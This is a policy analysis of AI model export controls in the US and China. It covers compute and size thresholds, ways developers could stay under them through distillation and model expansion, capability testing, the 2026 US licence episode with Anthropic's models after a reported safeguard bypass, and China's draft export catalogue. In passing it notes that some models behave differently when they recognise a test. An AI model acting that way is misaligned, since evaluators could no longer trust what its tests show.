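Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It meets the size test, and since one test is enough, its compute and rank don't matter. Its parameter count alone doesn't show whether it meets the compute test. With 40 trillion training tokens, for example, it would have reached 10²⁶ operations only if at least about 420 billion parameters, or 15 per cent of the total, were active for each token.

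Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, though, and China's Ministry of Commerce excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The draft therefore doesn't cover the released version, despite its size. It would cover a private successor of the same size, and might cover any listed training methods that Moonshot hasn't published.

The American rule would have had the same result, since 4E091 also excluded published weights. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, used chips subject to the EAR and exceeded 10²⁶ training operations, both governments could have claimed control over the weights.

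### Getting more capability from fewer counted operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, reasoning that with a fixed model design, more compute generally gives better results. It promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Compute is a sound proxy when comparing two models of the same design and date, but it becomes less reliable as methods change. Developers can also gain capability in several ways that a count of training operations reflects poorly or not at all.

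Ordinary progress probably has the largest effect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that rate had held for the 22 months between the rule's publication and its removal, a developer in November 2026 could have matched a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.5 × 10²⁵. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year. If officials keep lowering the threshold to compensate, it soon covers many more companies.

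Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can add a specialised skill with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A developer could take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tune it to find software flaws, and the total would barely change. 4E091 counted fine-tuning, but the total number of operations doesn't show what the developer used them for.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with relatively little computation. Anticipating this, BIS set a rule for models that used unpublished data from a single other model in more than a tenth of their training operations. The developer had to add the operations that produced the data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations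 used to train that model too.

Suppose the closed model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is the teacher for a student model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the teacher generates 30 per cent of the tokens, that takes another 3 × 10²⁴, at two operations per weight for each token. Adding the teacher's training brings the student's total to 1.26 × 10²⁶, and 4E091 would have covered it. If the teacher generated only 9 per cent of the tokens, the student's total would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁴, far below the rule's threshold.

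A developer could avoid this provision by staying under the limit or by publishing the teacher's outputs as a data set. To apply the provision, the developer also had to know how the teacher was trained. A company that distils a rival's model through an API usually doesn't know this, because the leading companies seldom disclose their training compute. In that case, the exporter can't apply even the simplest test from its own records.

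Developers can also expand an existing model by copying its layers, or by duplicating parts of it to make a mixture of experts, and then continuing to train it. The larger model starts with what the smaller one had learned, so it needs fewer operations than one trained from scratch. Under 4E091, a company had to count the earlier training of its own closed model, which limited how much expansion could lower the total. If it expanded someone else's published model, it could use the separate allowance for further training. An open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and expanded with another 2.4 × 10²⁵ would have stayed exempt at a total of 1.14 × 10²⁶. China's size test would be more likely to cover the expanded model, since expansion immediately raises the parameter count.

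Finally, users can get better results from a model by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the attempt that works. Suppose a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw in 5 per cent of attempts, and a computer can check each attempt automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. No training threshold counts this extra compute, and the developer cannot know at the time of export how much the recipient will use. Limiting the recipient's chips would address this more directly than classifying the model.

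### Testing what the model can do

Most of these problems arise because compute tests measure what went into a model rather than what it can do. A rule could instead test for dangerous abilities directly. An evaluator can give a model practice networks to break into, or measure how much it helps untrained people carry out laboratory tasks. A capability test would catch a small distilled model that a compute test misses, and would exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless.

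A rule based on capability tests would also shift the dispute from arithmetic to test design. A test shows only what the evaluators managed to get out of the model. Someone with better prompts, more tools or more attempts may get more, so a model that fails the test may still have the ability. An exporter that wants to avoid needing a licence has little reason to try hard. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The right way to test also depends on the export. For API access, it makes sense to test the model with its safeguards on, because the developer controls them. A recipient of the weights can remove the safeguards, so the evaluator of a weights export would have to remove them before testing.

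Random error matters more for a legal limit than for research. On a test of 200 independent tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the law required a licence at 50 per cent, whether a model needed one would depend partly on chance if its true rate was between roughly 43 and 57 per cent. More tasks would narrow the margin, but good tasks are expensive to write, and they stop being useful once developers have trained on them.

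Exporters can classify their own models only if the government publishes the test, but publishing it also lets developers train or adjust their models to produce the score they want. In some fields the government has little choice but to keep the test secret. A realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge, for example, may contain classified information.

The time and resources a test needs depend on what it measures. A set of automated coding problems may take hours and needs little besides computing power. A trial that measures whether a model helps novices in a real laboratory needs participants, supervisors and weeks of work, and the developer may have a newer model by the time it ends. Estimating compute takes almost no time or money by comparison.

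### What an exporter can settle alone

4E091 already combined the two approaches. Exporters could count operations themselves, but the exemption for weaker closed models depended on how capable the best open model was. Under the regulatory text in AGORA, a company could ask BIS to classify its model. It could also classify the model itself, but only by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any, and not on its own reading of the benchmarks.

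| Test | What the exporter needs to know | Can it decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published or not | Its own release terms | Yes |
| Total parameters | The model's files | Yes |
| Training operations | Its training records | Yes, unless it trained on outputs from someone else's closed model |
| Place in a ranking | Current results for rival models | Only if the rule names the ranking and the date |
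| Weaker than the best open model | An official view of the best open model and the compute needed to match it | Only once officials have published that view |
| Score on public benchmarks | Fixed tasks and test settings | Yes, but officials would need to be able to repeat the test |
| Dangerous capability | Specialist tests with the safeguards removed, some of them secret | It can screen the model, but a government evaluator should decide |

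Tests that an exporter can apply alone suit self-reporting, where nobody checks the answer before the export. A licensing regime can use harder tests because officials have time to examine the model before they decide, but developers still need a simple test to know when to apply. The natural way to combine the two is to evaluate models above a compute or size threshold, then use the results to determine which exports need permission. The threshold could then be fairly low without blocking many exports, though more models would need testing.

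The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach, although it regulates models placed on the European market rather than exports. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The Commission then considers any argument from the developer that the model does not pose that risk. It can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities. Export regulators would need a similar power to cover a small model like the distilled student described above, because its developer could otherwise apply the compute test honestly and conclude that it had nothing to report.

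## What happened when the United States required a licence for models in use?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and required a licence before any foreign person could receive either of two AI models. The department did not apply any published test. It withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, after Anthropic had made commitments to the government. This is the closest US case to a company's own commitments replacing a licence requirement for a model.

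### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small group of organisations, for defensive security work.

The first letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The law firm Spencer Fane's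 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

This was an is-informed letter, a tool the department had used fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to the legal forum Just Security. A chip exporter knows its buyer and can hold back a shipment, whereas Anthropic was running a service that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

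A letter like this would cover the API customers in Tokyo and Nairobi from the earlier example, as well as the Indian engineer in San Francisco, though the encryption rules and the AI Diffusion Rule had both exempted most employees like her. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because some foreign nationals are in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

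The second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Other foreign recipients still needed a licence, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

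Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because it had a short list of known users whom officials could approve by name. Officials couldn't approve Fable 5's users that way, so its return depended much more on how well its safeguards worked.

On 30 June a third letter lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on adding other partners, although it was no longer legally required to ask.

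Public accounts describe negotiations throughout, but none mentions Anthropic applying for a licence or the department granting one. In practice, the requirement worked as a ban, later with a list of exceptions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

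### Why the department acted

In his first letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. What prompted the letter is still in dispute.

The administration said that Amazon had warned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. A senior official complained that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P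 Global, 2026). He said that such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers found a bypass, but considers it minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

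More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work and considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody in government raised the issue with the company.

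Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence published, but it comes from the company under restriction and covers only the reported bypass. It does not settle whether Anthropic handled the warning badly or whether the wrong people had gained access to Mythos 5. Access by the wrong people would fit the diversion risk in the letter better than a mishandled warning would, since a company can be slow to answer officials without any foreign intelligence service gaining access.

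Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether this dispute influenced the export decision.

### The legal grounds and the objections

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specified exports of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia.

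Both grounds depend on there being an export, and the main objection is that remote access isn't one. BIS had said so in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere use. The government could reply that none of the companies that asked for the opinions offered a service that could find and exploit software flaws. That would be a reason to revise the opinions, but it doesn't explain how remote access became an export before BIS revised them.

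The letter may not have covered API access at all. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, which could mean only copies of the weights. Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating API access as a controlled release, and Anthropic evidently read it that way too, since it shut the service down. The second letter supports this broader reading. Anthropic restored the listed organisations' access after Lutnick exempted them, and they wouldn't have needed an exemption if the order had applied only to copies of the weights.

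Critics also cite the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would add remote access to the activities BIS can control. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The argument has some force, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing powers, and the House vote alone does not change the law.

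The two versions of the bill would affect AI models very differently. The House text covers a foreign person who reaches a controlled item over a network from another location. IAPS thinks this is broad enough to include finished software services, and therefore access to American models. The Senate version is narrower and, according to Office of Sen. McCormick (2025), covers people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use items on the Commerce Control List through rented servers, processors or storage. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers can train models.

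The Senate version could not support an order like the one Anthropic received. Most of the affected customers did not come from those four countries, and they were using a finished model, not renting servers. At the end of July the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, gave it a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of a larger measure such as the annual defence bill.

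A further objection is that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The best defence is that diversion can begin anywhere, since a customer in a friendly country could resell its account. This explains the restriction on customers abroad better than the one on Anthropic's staff, because a Canadian engineer at the company needed a licence while an American colleague with the same access did not.

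On 18 June four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks what would lead the department to lift the requirement, and whether other developers had received similar letters. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS need not consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. That may be a sufficient answer for the military-intelligence ground, but it is less clearly sufficient for the emerging-technology ground, which the members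 had asked about.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and, The Next Web (2026) reports, asked the judge to vacate the order. The complaint claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether BIS can license API access. Another short-lived letter could also go unreviewed, because the government can withdraw it before a judge decides.

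### What took the licence's place

Lutnick's final letter tied the withdrawal to commitments by Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a copy. The German broadcaster DW lists three commitments from the letter, and Anthropic published a longer list the same day.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; share threat reports before publishing them |
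| Safeguards | Proactively detect and address security risks | Investigate jailbreaks quickly; let officials test the new safeguards |
| New models | Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
| Shared work | No separate commitment reported | Provide staff and computing power for joint research; help develop a voluntary industry standard |

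The arrangement therefore includes reporting to the government, but this differs from the reporting that replaced encryption licences. A maker of sensitive encryption equipment tells BIS who bought it. Anthropic's published commitments concern what users do with its models and how well the safeguards work, and none requires it to name its customers or their countries. This suits a hosted model because the developer can monitor how customers use it after the sale, which a seller of network equipment usually can't do. Anthropic already required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

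The two lists also differ on how much Anthropic must report. Lutnick's letter refers to "any malicious activity", while the company promises to report "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns. Anthropic has hundreds of millions of users, so Lutnick's wording could mean constant reports of petty fraud. The company's wording lets it decide which incidents are significant. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, so the parties may have agreed on a threshold privately.

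Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, and the company acknowledges that the classifier blocks more harmless coding work than before. An export licence ordinarily affects only foreign recipients, but this change applied to American users too.

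The commitments are backed mainly by the threat of another licence requirement. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose one "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its promises. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion and so has a side in the dispute, but the wording that Thomas and colleagues quote supports its objection. Encryption exporters can read in the regulations what they must file and when, whereas Anthropic has to judge what will satisfy the department. Its competitors have no published terms from which to learn whether the same promises would protect them.

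### OpenAI's limited release and the months since

OpenAI ended up in a similar position, although no export control letter to it is publicly known. On 26 June it announced that it had shown its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government and, at the government's request, would release it first to a small group of partners. It had told officials who those partners were, a disclosure that resembles an encryption sales report more closely than anything in Anthropic's published commitments does. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government reviews unsustainable.

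The restriction seems to have been brief, since by 18 July Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, was already describing a GPT-5.6 model as competition for Anthropic's ordinary subscription plans. Because OpenAI agreed to the request, the government could delay access for Americans as well as foreigners, and nobody had to decide whether API access is an export.

In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, developers can offer the government early access to new models. Kessler also expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

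By early December 2026, no second letter of this kind to a model developer had become public, though others may exist because is-informed letters are private. BIS had not published a licence rule for models either. Its November rule on remote access applies to chips. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses that rule as a restriction on China's use of advanced computing.

### Licensing without published criteria

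Anthropic could not have predicted before 9 June that it would need a licence on 12 June, because the department had not said which abilities would trigger a requirement and the company had already gone through testing with the government. The suddenness probably did as much damage as the requirement. With about four months' notice, which exporters had for the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic could have started verifying users' nationality, or opened Fable 5 to checked customers first and everyone else later. The worldwide shutdown is therefore good evidence against imposing a nationality rule on a mass-market service overnight, but weak evidence against licensing such a service at all.

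Published criteria would also have forced the department to choose between two standards that Hoefer distinguishes. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the reported bypass gave little reason to restrict Fable 5 on that basis. Under the second, it would restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. The comparison would not help Anthropic then, but the department would also have had to explain why it did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced the same results. Licensing American exports could not have stopped Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that also produced them.

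Hoefer supports the stricter standard by arguing that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But Anthropic switched off two hosted models within hours, so a government can wait for somewhat better evidence before restricting API access than before restricting copies of the weights.

The United States has yet to apply a published licensing standard to a model in use, and this case provides little evidence of how one would work. It produced no applications, processing times or reasoned refusals, and it involved one company that was already in conflict with the government. There is also no public evidence that the eighteen days prevented an attack, or that they allowed one by taking a tool away from defenders. The AI Diffusion Rule doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it didn't restrict API access and BIS never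 enforced it.

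## How does China combine registration with licences?

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's lists of prohibited and restricted exports. While they collected comments, they required exporters of those technologies only to register, which is a form of self-reporting. Once the changes take effect, the same technologies can require a licence or be banned from export. China published its criteria before requiring licences, whereas the US Commerce Department demanded licences for two AI models in June 2026 without publishing any criteria.

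### Three classes of technology

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. A MOFCOM statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes three classes of technology. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export technologies outside the catalogue without a licence, but they must register the contract.

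An exporter must pass two reviews to get a licence. It applies before it negotiates, and officials have 30 working days to review the technical and trade sides. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which allows the exporter to negotiate in substance and sign a contract. The exporter then submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract has no legal effect until the licence is granted. The two reviews can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

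Contract registration for technologies that can be freely exported is much less demanding than licensing, because the contract is valid even if it isn't registered. But exporters use the registration certificate, like the licence, to deal with banks, tax offices and customs, so a company that doesn't register may have trouble getting paid. A developer that gives its model away doesn't have this incentive to register.

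A separate law covers dual-use items. *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), describes the two systems as parallel and only partly overlapping, so an exporter has to check both. Announcement No. 48 concerns only the technology catalogue.

### What the draft would add

The draft covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include techniques for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. The restricted ones include AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, which defenders also use.

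Several entries depend on a model's training data or a system's purpose. The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Both are legal categories for information that bears on national security and the economy, and core data is the more sensitive. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, notes that the data rules apply to models of any size. The draft would normally restrict exports of high-performance AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, but would prohibit exports of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

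The draft would restrict other large models if they meet one of its tests for compute, size or rank. The list also includes design methods for certain AI chips and the high-speed links that join chips in large clusters.

### Registering an export

Suppose Baidu wanted to install a copy of its ERNIE 5.0 model in a bank's own data centre in Riyadh. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, which puts it above the draft's size threshold.

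Baidu would first have to decide whether the draft covers its technology. The ministry's spokesperson confirmed in 央视新闻's Q&A transcript, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that exporters make this decision themselves. The parameter count settles it for ERNIE 5.0. An agent would be harder to classify, because its planning technology is restricted if it can split a job into at least 20 sub-tasks with set rates of accuracy and success, and the rates it achieves depend on which jobs the company tests. A company might also not know whether its training data included anything that officials would call important.

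Next, Baidu would check whether the deal is one that requires registration. The announcement names four cases:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of the technology;
- any other case in which MOFCOM tells exporters to register.

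The Riyadh contract is a licence for use abroad. A foreign takeover of Baidu would count too, even if every file stayed in Beijing. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), points out that the duty to register extends to cross-border investments and corporate deals. The last case is open-ended, and MOFCOM can use it much as BIS uses an is-informed letter, except that the company must register rather than get a licence.

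Baidu would then fill in a form on MOFCOM's online system before exporting. It would give basic details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. One form could cover several technologies sent to the bank at once, but Baidu would need another form for a second customer. MOFCOM therefore learns each buyer's name before the export, whereas the American annual report on encryption doesn't include customers' names.

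The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not finished by 16 October. If Baidu had signed in September and delivered half the system, it would have to register before sending the rest.

### Can registration stop an export?

The announcement mentions no approval, waiting period or power to refuse. As worded, it would let Baidu register and send the weights on the same day. The same seems to be true of technologies that the ministries intend to prohibit, so for now a company may be able to lawfully export something that it could not export later, even with a licence.

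MOFCOM said registration was meant to help it learn what companies want to export, manage exports better and guard against risk. Guarding against risk suggests that officials will act on some of what they read, and they would use other powers to do so. China's Foreign Trade Law has long let the ministry, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily restrict or ban exports of a technology that isn't in the catalogue. Officials can also block a foreign takeover under investment rules. Registration gives them the information in time to use these powers, if they act before the company exports. Informal pressure may matter more, since a Chinese company that got a discouraging phone call after registering would probably wait.

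The only public evidence of registration in practice is encouraging but limited. 玉渊谭天 wrote on 23 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Both did this within a week of the announcement. But the account is pro-government, doesn't name the models, and covers only two prominent companies that officials had strong reason to help.

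Companies want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow, according to 玉渊谭天. The announcement doesn't explain whether officials can reject an incomplete form, what penalty applies to a company that fails to register, or what happens to a registered deal still unfinished when the new list takes effect. The registration form also fits a sale better than an open-source release, which has no single recipient or destination.

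### Automatic licences

Once the list is in force, restricted technologies will need licences, but MOFCOM plans to grant some of them automatically. Its phrase for the result is 即报即出, roughly "export as soon as you report", which it says exporters will "basically" achieve. According to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, automatic licences and similar measures would cover:

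- open-source release of AI technology;
- computing centres abroad that a Chinese company builds and runs for itself;
- having chips manufactured abroad;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international technical standards;
- installing a restricted model abroad where the risk is fairly easy to control, such as on the company's own cloud.

MOFCOM promises further, unspecified help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025.

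The draft rules do not cover technology that is already public, such as Kimi K3's published weights, so it needs no licence. An equally large successor would be restricted technology until it was published, so Moonshot AI would need an automatic licence to publish it. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

American rules have no equivalent step, because a developer can publish ordinary model weights without telling BIS. The Chinese requirement is a small burden on developers as long as officials grant the licence on filing, but it gives the ministry advance notice of each major release and a procedure it could tighten. In July 2026 regulators were discussing limits on foreign downloads of Chinese models' weights, according to OODA Loop's news summary *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Gradient Flow's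 *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes the options at that stage, which ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For open-weight developers, the October draft is much closer to light registration.

Officials can't grant even an automatic licence for a prohibited technology, so a laboratory that wanted to publish a new tool for mutating malicious code presumably couldn't rely on the open-source provision.

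### Why API access is not an export

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) counts a transfer as an export if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. When a customer in Tokyo uses ERNIE 5.0 through an API, the weights stay on Baidu's servers and the customer receives only answers, so the ministry doesn't count this as an export. It treats apps, websites and software services the same way. If Baidu installs the model at a bank in Riyadh, the ministry does count it as an export, because a copy of the weights leaves China and the bank may be able to inspect, alter or pass on the files.

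BIS took a similar view of cloud services for years, until the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic put that position in doubt. China's ministry has stated its position in an official statement that explicitly covers AI models, so a Chinese developer selling API access abroad currently has clearer guidance than an American one.

The location of the servers still matters. If Baidu served its Tokyo customers from a data centre in Singapore, their API use would not be an export, but Baidu would first have to export the weights to Singapore. An automatic licence should cover that export if Baidu owns the cloud. If it rents servers from an American cloud company, it would have to persuade officials that the risk is just as controllable, and the ministry has not explained how it will assess this risk.

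The exclusion for "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own phone or computer is harder to reconcile with the test, because those users receive a copy. MOFCOM doesn't explain the exclusion, but it may regard such a model as a finished product, since it says that products made with listed technologies are outside the controls. Most models small enough for a phone would also fall below the draft's size and compute thresholds.

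| What the company does with a restricted model | Registration now | After the list takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sells use through an API, app, website or software service | Apparently not | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Unclear | No licence |
| Copies it to its own cloud abroad | Unclear, because nobody else receives it | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently yes, since DeepSeek and MiniMax registered | Automatic licence |
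| Installs it in a foreign customer's data centre | Yes | Ordinary licence, unless officials accept that the risk is controllable |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| Comes under foreign control while the technology stays in China | Yes | Unclear |

### From TikTok to Manus

The catalogue had already affected the planned sale of TikTok's American business. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the business. Two weeks later, on 28 August, the Chinese ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list, with immediate effect. TikTok depends on the algorithm that picks each user's next video, so a buyer who wanted it now needed the Chinese government's consent. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua the next day that ByteDance should consider suspending its sale talks.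 ByteDance applied for a licence in September. The authorities announced no decision, and the planned sale to a group led by Oracle and Walmart was never completed.

The requirement came up again after Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. In September 2025 Chinese officials accepted a framework under which ByteDance would license the algorithm to a new American company, and MOFCOM said it would review the technology export under Chinese law. The new company took over in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20 per cent. Because of one line added to the catalogue, Beijing had a say in the sale for more than five years without having to publish a refusal.

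A company could still try to leave China before selling itself. Manus, a start-up that released a popular AI agent in spring 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 credits the case with pushing officials towards the new rules. Under Announcement No. 48, a start-up with a listed technology would have to register when it transferred its intellectual property to a Singapore company, possibly months before an American buyer appeared.

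### Why now?

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It argues that other large economies control similar technologies and that criminals or hostile groups could attack critical infrastructure with AI that writes malicious code. It also wants to keep AI under human control while supporting open-source work and international cooperation.

Outside observers give more weight to rivalry with the United States. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the draft as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to that competition. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, sees it as a sign that the two countries' trade truce is fragile and warns that Washington may retaliate. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026),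 a brief by the American think tank FDD, had described Beijing in July as caught between its open-source strategy and the dangers of more advanced models. Commenting on the new draft in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan said that updating the catalogue helps stop advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked".

The misuse argument explains the draft's entries on malicious code well but its treatment of large models poorly. A criminal abroad could still use ERNIE 5.0 through an API, or download a new open-weight model after its developer got an automatic licence. A foreign company trying to buy an unpublished model or its developer would face much more scrutiny. For large models, the draft does more to keep ownership and know-how in China than to keep capabilities away from foreign users. The inclusion of solar manufacturing,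 in which Chinese companies lead the world, also suggests that the draft is partly meant to protect an industrial advantage, although MOFCOM cites military and space uses of solar technology.

### After the comment period

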